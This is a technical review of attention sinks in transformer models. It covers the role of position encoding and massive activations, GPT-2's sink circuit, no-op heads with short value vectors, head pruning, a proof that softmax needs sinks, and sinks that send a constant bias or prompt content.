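Most recent open models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. *What are you sinking?* (2025) argues that this favours the first token because its key isn't rotated at all. However, under RoPE, position affects the score between two tokens only through the distance between them. Adding 100 to every position would rotate the first token's key but leave all the scores unchanged.

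Kiya and colleagues tested RoPE's role by giving the first token's key the rotation of a random later position. As the table shows, the sink rate changed by at most about two percentage points in four models and rose in Mistral-7B. They changed only the key's rotation, so the queries' rotation could still play some role.

Gu and colleagues trained six small models, each handling position differently. All six had attention sinks, including the one with no explicit position encoding, which had a sink rate of 20%. The model with RoPE had the lowest rate, at 18%.

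Position encoding can still affect how well a sink works. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* reports that in models with RoPE, attention to the sink falls to zero when a text exceeds the training length, while in models without RoPE it remains stable. Over long distances, RoPE's rotations scatter the separate clusters of queries and keys until they overlap. Some ordinary keys then get positive scores that are higher than the sink's. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) notes that a slower-rotating version of RoPE can create extra sinks at other positions.

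### Sinks without massive activations

In ordinary Llama models, sinks and massive activations appear so close together that one seems to cause the other. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) concludes that sinks result from the massive activation, which makes the first token's keys very similar across texts, and are not an artefact of softmax. Sun and colleagues tested whether either can occur without the other by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with one change at a time. They count a head towards the sink rate if any token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 0.3 of the attention on average.

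| Change to training or architecture | Sink rate | Peak activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich variant that normalises queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh in place of RMSNorm | 61.0% | 153 |
| No weight decay | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Sandwich normalisation adds a second RMSNorm after each block, which limits how much the block can add to the residual stream. This cut the peak activation by 86% but barely changed the sink rate. DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately, so a huge value in one coordinate can't shrink the others. The model using it had more sinks than the baseline, even though its peak activation was 25 times smaller.

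The last two rows show the opposite. Without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the peak tripled while the sink rate fell. A model trained to predict only tokens that had at least 1,000 others before them reached a peak ten times the baseline, with less than a third as many sink heads. Massive activations are thus neither necessary for sinks nor enough to produce many of them. The account in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* may hold for standard models, but not for every transformer. It may not even hold for every standard model, since the sink appeared in an earlier layer than the massive activation when Kiya and colleagues moved BOS in Mistral-7B.

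The number of dimensions in each head had a much larger effect on sinks. In models with 32 heads, Sun and colleagues measured a sink rate of 4.1% with 8 dimensions per head, 27.9% with 32 and 46.0% with 128. They suggest that a small head has too little room to keep the sink's key apart from ordinary keys. The models with small heads also had much less attention capacity overall and predicted text less well, so this comparison exaggerates the effect of head size. With the total number of dimensions fixed, the sink rate still rose from 11.0% with 512 heads of 8 dimensions to 46.0% with 32 heads of 128, so head size also matters in its own right.

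### A different circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 gives each position its own learned vector and adds a learned bias $b_Q$ to every query in a head. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) shows that the model's attention sink depends on both. The bias adds the same term, $b_Q \cdot k_j$, to token $j$'s score for every query, so a token whose key aligns with the bias gets extra attention from all of them.

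The first token's key lines up with the query bias. The feed-forward block of the first layer gives the vector for position 1 massive activations in three of its 768 coordinates, and the key matrices of later layers map those coordinates onto a direction close to the query bias. No other position has a key component that lines up this way.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each part by altering it in the smallest GPT-2 model as the model processed 300 texts of 40 tokens. They measured how much attention tokens in the second half of each text paid to the first token in layers 4 to 11. The first token normally received 56% of that attention, compared with about 3.4% if attention were spread evenly. Its share fell to 25% when they removed the query bias and to 37% when they disabled the three coordinates in the key matrices. Disabling three random coordinates had no effect.

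The position vector mattered most. When the first token got the vector for position 2, its share of attention fell to 1.7%, half of what it would get if attention were spread evenly. Swapping the first two tokens' processed position signals after the first feed-forward block had nearly the same effect, while swapping their raw position vectors at that point had almost none. Erasing the first token's own embedding left its share at 56%.

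### Whether one mechanism explains all sinks

Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single circuit explains all sinks, because each part of GPT-2's sink circuit is missing from some model that still has sinks. This is convincing, because sinks form in Llama models, which have no query bias, and in one of Gu and colleagues' models, which had no position encoding. Sun and colleagues also trained a model with no feed-forward blocks, and it had a sink rate of 74%.

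In both GPT-2 and Llama, early layers give the first token a key that hardly changes from text to text, and the queries of many heads share a component that matches it. In GPT-2, that component comes from the query bias. In Llama it must come from something else, and Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that a constant feature in the residual stream could have the same effect.

Another experiment suggests that the constant key is the essential part. Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key that belonged to no token and had a value vector of zero. The extra key became the sink in 73% of heads, the first token's sink rate fell to zero, and the massive activations disappeared. Massive activations therefore seem to be one way for a model without a built-in constant key to produce one.

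This would also explain why a token that is always the same can replace the first token as the sink. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that a fixed token near the start of every training text attracts the attention that would otherwise go to the first token, but that this attention goes to the first token again when the fixed token is about 16 or more positions in. One possible reason is that the tokens before the fixed one can't attend to it, so they need another sink.

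The shared pattern doesn't explain every case. Sun and colleagues say that their DynamicTanh model uses "alternative strategies" to make the first token a sink, but they don't identify them. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* distinguishes sinks that form in the same layer as the BOS sink from further levels of sinks, which may have a different origin. In BERT and vision transformers, no mask isolates any token, so a [SEP] token or a background patch would have to attend mostly to itself to become isolated, as delimiters seem to do in Llama. BERT's [SEP] tokens do attend mostly to themselves and each other, but Clark and colleagues measured this in a fully trained model, so their result can't show whether the isolation came before or after the sink.

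## Heads that use the sink to write almost nothing

The tenth attention head in layer 8 of BERT links direct objects to their verbs. Clark and colleagues found that it picked the right verb 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for a rule that always picks the word two places back. Most words in a sentence are not direct objects, but softmax still makes their attention weights sum to 1. In this head, words other than nouns mostly attended to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues therefore suggested that attention to [SEP] works as a no-op, in which the head adds almost nothing to tokens its function doesn't apply to.

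This only works if [SEP] has a short value vector, so that even a large weight on it adds very little.

### The example with vector lengths

In the four-token example, BOS received 2.4 of the 3 units of attention. Suppose its value vector has a norm (length) of 0.05, while the other three tokens' value vectors each have a norm of 1. Multiplying each token's attention by its value vector's norm changes the ranking.

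| | BOS | The | cat | sat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column sum of attention | 2.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Norm of value vector | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Norm-weighted column sum | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Average over permitted readers | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.05 |

BOS falls from first to third by column sum. It comes last if we divide each column sum by the number of tokens that could attend to that column, as received attention does.

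The head's output also becomes small. "The" gives 0.9 of its attention to BOS and 0.1 to itself, so BOS contributes a vector of length 0.045 and "The" contributes one of length 0.1. Their sum has a length of at most 0.145. If "The" had given all its attention to itself, the update would have had a length of 1, so although the head cannot turn off completely, attending to BOS shortens its update by at least 85%.

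### Testing the idea on BERT's [SEP]

Clark and colleagues tested their suggestion by asking how much BERT's predictions depend on attention to [SEP]. They computed the gradient of the model's loss with respect to each attention weight, which measures how quickly the loss changes as that weight changes. From the formula for a head's output, this gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ij}} = g_i \cdot (W_O\, v_j)$$

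where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output for token $i$. It is small if token $j$ offers a short vector, or if that vector points in a direction that doesn't matter to the loss.

The gradients for attention to [SEP] become very small from layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] also becomes high. Slightly changing the attention to [SEP] in those layers therefore makes little difference to BERT's predictions. We would expect this from a no-op, but a gradient only describes small changes. It also describes the effect of changing each weight alone, whereas attention that leaves [SEP] has to go to another token, which may have a much longer value vector.

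Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the vectors directly, using Clark and colleagues' Wikipedia data. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the vector that the head would add to the residual stream:

$$A_{ij}\,\lVert W_O\, v_j\rVert$$

The length of a value vector is measured after the output matrix is applied, because that matrix can stretch or shrink the vector. By this measure, which we can call norm-weighted attention, [SEP], [CLS], commas and full stops generally contributed little, even though they received a lot of attention.

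The vectors' lengths varied enough to matter. In an average head, the standard deviation was 22% of the mean. In one head in the second layer, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

Kobayashi and colleagues then checked whether tokens with high attention weights tended to have short vectors. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that the vector always gets shorter as the weight rises.

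| Token type | Rank correlation between attention weight and vector length |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

The correlation for [SEP] is better evidence for a no-op than a low average vector length would be, because it suggests that [SEP]'s vectors are shortest in the heads that attend to it most.

A token with a short vector isn't necessarily a sink. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that common words have shorter vectors than rare ones (a rank correlation of 0.75 between length and frequency rank), but a word's frequency was almost unrelated to the attention it received. BERT seems to discount common words in general by giving them short vectors.

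### What lengths miss

Kobayashi and colleagues describe a high weight and a short vector as cancelling each other out. Value vectors can also cancel by pointing in opposite directions. Suppose a head gives half its attention to each of two tokens whose value vectors have length 1 and point in opposite directions. Norm-weighted attention assigns each token a contribution of 0.5, even though the head writes nothing.

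Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, propose a measure that takes direction into account. If $o_i$ is the output and $\tilde v_j = W_O v_j$ is the vector that token $j$ offers, its contribution is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot (A_{ij}\,\tilde v_j)}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = A_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert \tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

The contributions to each output sum to 1, like attention weights, but a contribution is negative when a token's vector points against the output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone mostly use the combined output of all the heads in a layer as $o_i$. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average cosine between a token's vector and this output was only 0.012, so these vectors oppose the output about as often as they reinforce it. A vector's length alone can therefore be a misleading measure of any token's contribution, not only a sink's.

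In the same model, the first token received 71% of the attention on average but contributed 14% of the layer's output. In the smaller 1B model, it received 63% and contributed 24%. Attention scores therefore exaggerate the hub's influence. Still, 14% is a lot for one token, since the first token's even share would be 1–2% in a text of several hundred tokens. The figure also averages positive and negative contributions, which partly cancel, so the typical contribution could be larger in size.

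A hub score also poorly predicts when the hub contributes. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention weight alone explained 8% of the variation in the first token's contribution, compared with 45% for later tokens. The length and direction of the first token's vector together explained 73%.

### Heads that switch between two modes

If heads use the sink as a no-op, the same head should write a lot when its function applies and very little when it doesn't. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open language model from Google, that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to BOS. In their example, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and BOS had the shortest. They compare the head to an if-else statement.

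This head is in the first layer, so it computes value vectors directly from the tokens' starting vectors. BOS's short value vector can't result from a massive activation, which would have to form in a later block. A model can therefore learn a no-op without the massive activation that Llama models use. But this is only one head, and Barbero and colleagues chose it because earlier work had already explained what it does.

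Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, call a head active for a token if it contributes significantly to the token's residual stream, and dormant if it contributes minimally. They trained a small transformer with one attention head and one feed-forward block on an artificial task. Each text starts with BOS, followed by characters drawn from a fixed table of probabilities that depend on the previous character. The exception is that after a "t", "e" or space, the correct next character is a copy of the one before the "t", "e" or space, so "at" is followed by "a".

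The feed-forward block can learn the table because a lookup needs only the current character. Copying needs attention because it requires information from an earlier position. The trained model used the feed-forward block for the table and the attention head for copying. At the three trigger characters, the head attended to the previous position. At every other character it attended to BOS, which had the shortest value vector in the text.

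Guo and colleagues think that BOS's high attention and short value vector reinforce each other during training. When a head should write nothing, anything that BOS contributes is an error, so training shortens its value vector. A shorter vector makes BOS a better place to put unneeded attention, so training increases the attention it gets. In checkpoints from the training of OLMo, an open 7-billion-parameter model, the sink's value vector shrank steadily, consistent with the first half of this account. The sink's lead in attention score grew at the predicted rate in the small model, but the evidence for this in OLMo was inconclusive.

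One head in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B is active on code from GitHub but dormant on Wikipedia articles, where its attention concentrates on the first token. A head that looks idle on one kind of text may therefore be useful on another.

### Why a strong no-op sink needs a short vector

A head could also write nothing by spreading its attention over several tokens whose vectors cancel. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that this becomes impossible as attention concentrates on one token. Suppose every token in some group gives the sink $s$ at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention, the head's output for each of them is at most $\delta$ long, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$. Then

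$$\lVert v_s\rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

The other tokens receive at most $\epsilon$ of the attention, so their combined contribution has length at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$. The sink's contribution is the output minus theirs, so its length is at most $\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}$. Dividing by the sink's minimum weight gives the bound on its value vector.

If the longest value vector has a length of 1 and the output is at most 0.05, a sink that gets 99% of the attention must have a value vector no longer than about 0.06. The limit rises to 0.17 at 90% and 0.5 at 70%. At 50% or less, the sink's vector can be as long as any other. At the usual threshold of 0.3, the sink rate includes many heads that could write nothing because their value vectors cancel out, or could write a great deal. A high sink rate is therefore compatible with long value vectors.

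Fesser and colleagues also tested which method training produces. In their conditional damping task, a single attention head receives random vectors and must output zero for any token whose dot product with a fixed vector is positive. For the other tokens, about half of the total, it must output the token's own vector, so a head that is always off or always on would fail.

In all their runs, training produced a sink with a value vector close to zero, rather than a head that spreads its attention over value vectors that cancel. The matrix that combines queries and keys, $W_Q W_K^\top$, also developed one dominant direction, which suggests that a single feature determines when the head attends to the sink. The runs show that a head can learn a conditional no-op, but because the task requires exact zeros, they don't show how often language models need one.

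### How many heads a model can do without

If a head writes almost nothing, deleting its output should do little harm. Guo and colleagues tried this with three heads in Llama-2-7B, one at a time, and found that the effect on the loss could depend on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted many heads at once. They tested 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

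Researchers scored every head in six ways, using its attention weights, its value vectors or its output. They then divided each score by the average for the head's layer, which gave six more scores. For each exam question, they zeroed the output of the heads with the most extreme scores, so the zeroed heads could differ between questions. On average, they could zero more than 12% of a model's heads and keep its accuracy within 1% of the original.

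Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared 12 scores for identifying heads they could delete. The best was the average length of a head's output vectors across the tokens of a text, relative to other heads in its layer. It ranked first for 8 of the 14 models and in the top three for 13. A score based only on attention to the first token missed more than 7% of the inactive heads, partly because a head can also write very little by attending to several tokens with short vectors. When they set each score to select about 10% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B, even the two most similar selections had in common only 58% of the heads chosen by either score.

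The 12% is much lower than the share of heads with sinks. Barbero and colleagues found that BOS gets more than 80% of the attention in 46% of Llama 3.1 8B's heads. One explanation is that most of these heads are dormant for most tokens but not all. Deleting the apostrophe head for a whole question, for example, would remove its large updates after apostrophes as well as its small ones elsewhere. Another explanation is that heads write something useful even when they attend to the sink. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it deletes a head for every token in the question, but it does show that a head with a sink isn't necessarily dispensable.

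### A task that requires a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that softmax transformers can't solve one kind of task without a sink, so sinks there aren't just a result of how the model was trained. In this task, each text starts with BOS and contains one trigger token at a random position. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far, leaving out BOS. At every other position it must output zero.

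The theorem concerns models with a single softmax attention layer. For any small $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level below which every such model satisfies

$$A_{i1} \ge 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{at every non-trigger position } i$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over random texts. In other words, a model that does the task almost perfectly must put almost all its attention on BOS whenever it has to output zero.

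The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the model gives a substantial share of its attention to an ordinary token at a position where it must output zero. Ran-Milo considers short texts, which have too few other tokens to cancel the unwanted vector, so the value matrix must map the ordinary token to almost nothing. But the model uses the same value matrix at the trigger, where it must include that token in the average. Two texts that differ only in that token would then get nearly the same answer, although the correct answers differ. BOS avoids this problem because the model never has to report its content, so its value vector can be zero.

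As a control, Ran-Milo replaces softmax with ReLU, a function that turns negative scores into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU attention weights don't have to sum to 1, so they can all be zero. He constructs a one-layer ReLU model that does the task perfectly and never attends to BOS from any position other than the trigger. The model divides its weights by the number of tokens so far, excluding BOS, to compute an average. The proof for softmax also covers any other form of attention whose weights always sum to at least some positive amount, provided that adding a token never raises the weights on the others. The sink is therefore necessary because the weights must add up to some positive amount, rather than because softmax uses an exponential.

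Models trained on texts of 16 tokens behaved as the theorem predicts. In the softmax model, attention to BOS was close to 1 at every non-trigger position across 1,000 test texts, while in the ReLU model it stayed close to 0.

The theorem makes several assumptions that real language models don't meet:

- The models have one attention head per layer, with no feed-forward blocks or residual connections.
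- BOS has no content, and each token carries an explicit label that marks it as BOS, the trigger or an ordinary token.
- The model's error is its largest error at any position in any possible text, so even rare mistakes count.

The guarantee is also much weaker for models with several layers, because only one layer has to have a sink, at one non-trigger position. Ran-Milo trained models with up to four layers of four heads, this time with residual connections. Sinks still formed in some heads but not all, while the ReLU versions had none.

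A larger gap between the theorem and the no-op account of language models is that the theorem assumes a task in which the correct output is zero. It proves that softmax needs a sink for that task, but not that the heads of a language model need to output zero. A small, fixed update might work just as well. The apostrophe head and the Llama head that goes dormant on Wikipedia behave much as the task requires, but they are only two of thousands of sink heads.

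### Do sinks suppress other tokens?

Cunningham and Muça Cirone object that sinks are not passive. In Llama 3.1 8B, the value vectors of ordinary tokens tend to point in broadly similar directions, with an average pairwise cosine of about 0.2. The first token's value vector points away from them, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If only that vector's short length mattered, there would be no reason for it to point in a particular direction.

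Cunningham and Muça Cirone propose that the sink counteracts a side effect of softmax. Softmax gives even irrelevant tokens some weight, and because the tokens' vectors are partly aligned, many tiny weights can add up to a noticeable contribution in their shared direction. The sink's vector offsets this contribution, so they call sinks active suppressors of information.

One consequence is that a head's output is shortest when the sink gets only part of its attention. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found the minimum at sink weights well below 1. If $\alpha$ is the sink's weight, $v_s$ is its vector and $w$ is the weighted average of the other tokens' vectors, the minimum is at

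$$\alpha = \frac{\lVert w\rVert^2 - v_s\cdot w}{\lVert w - v_s\rVert^2}$$

To estimate the size of this effect, suppose the sink has a vector of length 0.05, as in the four-token example, and the remaining attention is spread over many tokens with vectors of length 1. With the cosines measured in Llama, the output is shortest when the sink gets about 94% of the attention. Its length is then 0.042, compared with 0.05 when the sink gets all the attention, so the suppression here only makes a small update slightly smaller. If the sink's vector were four times as long, the output would be shortest at about 75%, with a length of 0.14 rather than 0.2. Both cases refine the no-op account, because a head that cancels stray contributions comes closer to writing nothing.

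The more serious challenge comes from an experiment in which Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They scaled the vector by a factor between 1 and 0 and let the model compute its attention weights as usual. Average perplexity over 128 texts of 1,024 tokens rose steadily as the vector got shorter, whereas it should have changed little if the vector contributed nothing useful. They show the size of the increase only in a plot.

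Larger updates from the heads are unlikely to explain the rise in perplexity. In the numerical example, a head that gives the sink 90% of its attention writes a vector of length 0.047. With the sink's vector set to zero, the other tokens alone produce a vector of length 0.045, but its direction is different. Cunningham and Muça Cirone show this change in direction for one of Llama's heads. Its smallest outputs normally pointed away from the region containing 90% of the ordinary value vectors, but all of them moved into that region when the sink's vector was zero.

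The experiment therefore shows that the model depends on the sink's value vector, but there are at least two possible reasons. One is suppression, as Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue. Another is that the vector acts as a constant bias, a non-zero update that is nearly the same for every input. Since the sink's value vector hardly changes between texts, later layers could have learned to rely on it. Zeroing it in 29 layers at once would then remove hundreds of small updates that the rest of the model needs, whether or not they suppress anything. It would also remove every attention update to the first token, which attends only to itself, and this could change the sink's keys and values in later layers.

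In a second experiment in the paper, Cunningham and Muça Cirone deleted the value vectors of the most attended tokens, including sinks, and the models collapsed immediately. This result is more dramatic but harder to interpret, because the deletion also affected highly attended tokens that weren't sinks, and it covered the earliest layers, where the first token's attention output helps to trigger its massive activation. The experiment on layers 2 to 30 largely avoids both problems.

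The term "no-op" still describes what a head does to a single token when it puts nearly all its attention on a sink with a very short vector. But the sink's vector does matter to the model, at least in Llama 3.1 8B. (In image models, Fesser and colleagues found that zeroing the shortest sink vectors changed little.) A direct test of suppression would keep the sink's vector at its normal length but turn it perpendicular to the other tokens' vectors. If perplexity rose as much as it does when the vector is set to zero, the vector would matter because it opposes the others. If perplexity hardly rose, the vector's direction would matter less than its presence.

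## Sinks that send a shared signal to many tokens

Shrinking the first token's value vector made Llama 3.1 8B worse at predicting text, so some sinks seem to send something that the model uses. Whatever the sink $s$ sends, a head adds this to the residual stream of token $i$:

$$A_{is}\,\tilde v_s, \qquad \tilde v_s = W_O v_s$$

There are three possibilities for the vector $\tilde v_s$:

- It is close to zero (a null value), so heads can use the sink as a no-op.
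- It has a substantial length but is nearly the same for every input (a constant bias).
- It has a substantial length and depends on the input (a content broadcast), so every token that attends to the sink receives information about the text or image.

All three can produce the same column of attention weights. The length of the vector distinguishes a null value from the other two, but distinguishing a constant bias from a content broadcast requires comparing inputs. One way is to replace the sink's vector while keeping the attention weights fixed:

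| Replacement for the sink's vector | Null value | Constant bias | Content broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Little effect | Effect | Effect |
| The sink's vector from another input | Little effect | Little effect | Effect |
| An ordinary token's vector | Effect | Effect | Effect |

The second row matters most for deciding whether a hub distributes information, because a vector that never changes can't carry information about the input.

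### What a BOS token can send

In a model with a causal mask, BOS can't broadcast information about the rest of the prompt, because its vector doesn't depend on later tokens. Each head computes the same value vector for BOS in every prompt. Tokens in a prefix shared by several prompts, such as fixed instructions at the start of every chat, also have the same value vectors in each of those prompts.

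Only the weight on BOS can vary. In the four-token example, "The" receives 0.9 times the BOS vector and "sat" receives 0.7 times it. A low weight means other tokens matched the reader's query better, and later layers could in principle use this as a sign that the head attended to something relevant. But that information comes from the reader and the other tokens it can attend to, because BOS only supplies the fixed vector that the weight multiplies.

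In an ordinary language model, BOS can therefore supply only a null value or a constant bias. Both can occur in the same model, since the BOS value vector could be negligible in one head and substantial in another.

### Whether models use the constant vector

Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, argue that the sink supplies a constant bias in Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes video, audio and text. They removed attention heads one at a time and tested the model on video questions. Removing a head that gave the sink 76% of its attention improved the overall score by 1.4%, while removing one that gave it 78% lowered the score by 3.9%. They infer that sink values do more than absorb attention. However, a head that is dormant for most tokens can still be important for a few, so the drop might be unrelated to what the sink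 sends.

Setting the largest coordinate of the sink's key to zero removed most of the attention to the sink and lowered accuracy on one video benchmark from 65.8% to 61.3%. The drop shows that the model depends on the sink, but not why. The attention moved to tokens with longer value vectors, which would also lower accuracy in a model that used its sink purely as a no-op.

In their most relevant experiment, Yoo and colleagues rotated the head outputs of other tokens towards the sink's value vector. Scores on three tests rose by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points, and attention to the sink fell. They suggest that tokens no longer had to attend to the sink once they had received its bias directly. This is possible, but the rotation also changes the queries in later layers, which could weaken their match with the sink's key for other reasons. Comparing this with rotation towards an unrelated direction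 would help separate the two explanations.

*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence because it swaps the sink's vector between inputs. It examines π0.5, a robot controller that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model generates 50 action tokens at a time, which attend to each other and to a prefix of BOS, image and language tokens. In 12 of the 18 layers, BOS received more attention than all the image tokens or all the language tokens. In layer 1, it received 78% of the attention, but its value vector had a length of 0.73. The median length was 12.50 for image tokens and 6.19 for language tokens.

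They then changed the BOS value in 15 starting situations. Setting it to zero moved the planned actions by a median of 0.238, while replacing it with the BOS value from another situation moved them by only 0.003. The policy therefore depends on the vector, despite its small norm, but hardly at all on which situation it came from, which makes it a constant bias by the second row of the table.

This result may be more informative about training than the result for an ordinary language model. The paper describes the prefix tokens as attending only to the prefix, and mentions no causal mask within it. If BOS can attend to the images and the instruction, its value stays the same even though nothing forces it to.

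The bias affected the robot's behaviour but did not help it. In simulated household tasks, zeroing the BOS value raised the number of successes from 107 to 140 out of 250, and a second run gave a smaller gain of 6 percentage points. Zheng and colleagues report this for one trained version of the model and do not determine the cause. Removing BOS from the attention calculation also removes the bias, yet it changed the actions by only 0.036. The effect of zeroing may therefore depend on how the other tokens' contributions are scaled, as well as on the missing vector.

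In the same study, the first and last action tokens, which earlier work had called sinks, attracted the most attention within the plan, but the content of other action tokens mattered more. Together, the two tokens received 5.4% of the attention on action tokens, compared with 4% if attention were spread evenly. Their value vectors had ordinary lengths, so they aren't null sinks. But replacing the directions of these vectors with those from another situation lowered the success rate by only 3 to 7 points, whereas doing the same to the third and fourth action tokens lowered it by 28 points. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the robot carries out only the first five actions before planning again, so it never carries out the last one.

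### Letting BOS read the prompt

If BOS lacks content only because of the causal mask, changing the mask should let it carry some. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) tested this on language and vision-language models without retraining them. While the model processed the prompt, they let BOS attend to every prompt token in one layer and left the mask otherwise unchanged. Later layers then computed the BOS key and value from a vector that included information about the prompt.

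They first confirmed that the normal BOS vector barely varies between inputs in two Qwen vision-language models. After the change, it varied about as much as an ordinary token's vector in one model and more in the other. To check whether this variation carried information, they compared each BOS vector with the average vector of the other tokens in each of 500 inputs. Depending on the layer, the closest average came from the same input up to 68% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and up to 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% for random guessing.

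BOS can therefore carry a recognisable summary of the prompt, but there is less evidence that later layers use it. On two benchmarks that test reasoning about images, all four vision-language models scored 0.7 to 2.6 percentage points higher with Zhu and colleagues' method than with the best competing method. The gains are small, since scores on those benchmarks often varied by one to three points between runs. Zhu and colleagues chose the layer separately for each model and benchmark, using a tenth of the questions, which they left out of the final test.

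Once BOS carried content, later tokens attended less to it, which makes the gains harder to interpret. Attention to BOS fell by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B and 2 points in Llama 3.1 8B, and moved to the image, the passage or the question. The models may have improved because they used the summary, or because they attended more to the original material. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't separate these explanations. Llama's improvement is some evidence for the summary, because its attention hardly moved. Its average score over four text benchmarks was 3.6 points above the best alternative, although plain prompting scored higher on one of them.

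The loss of attention also fits the earlier finding that a sink needs a nearly constant key, since information about the prompt makes the key vary. There may be a trade-off between how much attention a sink receives and how much information about the prompt it can send to other tokens.

Yoo and colleagues also relaxed the mask on sink tokens, from the layer where the sink first appears to the second-to-last layer. The head outputs at those tokens stayed nearly identical, and accuracy rose by at most 0.25 points. The sink probably already has a massive activation at the first of these layers, so normalisation would shrink anything the token gathers to almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues may have seen larger effects because some of the layers they chose come before this point, though the models also differ.

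### How to recognise a shared update

Tokens after BOS, and all tokens in models without a causal mask, can gather information before they become hubs. Fesser and colleagues derived a way to tell when such a hub dominates what a head writes. Put the head's outputs for all $n$ tokens into a matrix $O$ with one row per token, and let $a_s$ be the column of attention weights on the sink. Then

$$O = a_s v_s^{\top} + E$$

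where $E$ contains the contributions of all the other tokens. Every row of $a_s v_s^{\top}$ is a multiple of the same vector $v_s$, so this part of the matrix has rank one. If every token gives the sink at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention, no row of $E$ is longer than $\epsilon$ times the longest value vector. At 95% attention, for example, the other tokens can move each output by at most 5% of that length.

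Real outputs are never exactly rank one, so Fesser and colleagues measure the stable rank, which is

$$\frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The singular values $\sigma_k$ measure how far the outputs extend in each of several perpendicular directions, and $\sigma_1$ is the largest. Singular values of 10 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.01, while 10 and 10 give 2. A stable rank near 1 means the head writes nearly the same vector to every token, apart from its scale.

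The stable rank doesn't depend on the size of the update, so it can't rule out a null sink by itself. Fesser and colleagues therefore also measure the length of the sink's value vector, and call a sink broadcast-like if that length is normal and the update's stable rank is near 1. This covers both constant biases and content broadcasts, because the criteria are applied to one input at a time. If every patch of a cat photo receives the same vector, the update has a stable rank near 1 whether the patches of a car photo receive that vector or a different one.

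Tokens can also remain distinct after a rank-one update. If a head adds exactly the same vector to all of them, the differences between them don't change.

### A task that requires a content broadcast

To find out what a real content broadcast looks like, Fesser and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer, with one head per layer, on sequences of 32 random vectors. One fixed direction determines which token is the source: the token whose vector extends furthest in that direction. The model must add a rotated copy of the source's vector to every token,

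$$y_i = x_i + R\,x_{j^*}$$

where $j^*$ is the position of the source and $R$ is a fixed rotation. The source changes from one sequence to the next, so the model has to find it, read its content and send that content everywhere.

Both layers of the trained model developed a strong sink at the source. The average token gave it 93% of its attention in the first layer and 97% in the second. Fesser and colleagues then changed the source's value vector in one layer at a time, keeping the attention weights fixed. They measured the error against the correct answer for the original sequence and against the answer that would be correct if the source came from another sequence.

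| Source's value vector | Layer changed | Error, original source | Error, other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | 0.048 | 1.914 |
| Zero | First | 4.365 | 6.885 |
| From the other sequence's source | First | 0.102 | 1.868 |
| Zero | Second | 3.073 | 3.150 |
| From the other sequence's source | Second | 1.949 | 0.230 |
| From an ordinary token in the other sequence | Second | 2.013 | 2.123 |

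In the second layer, replacing the vector made the model add the other sequence's content to all its tokens. Substituting an ordinary vector changed the output by a similar amount but didn't produce either correct answer. This is strong evidence for a content broadcast, because the experiment controls what the tokens receive.

The first layer's sink attracted almost as much attention, and setting its vector to zero did even more damage, but a vector from another sequence worked nearly as well as the original. By the test in the table at the start of this section, this sink mostly sends a constant bias, even though the model was trained specifically to broadcast content. Heavy attention and damage from zeroing are therefore not enough to show that a sink broadcasts content. In another run, the model sent the content in the first layer, and tokens in the second layer mostly attended to themselves,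 so the layer that sends the content can vary between runs.

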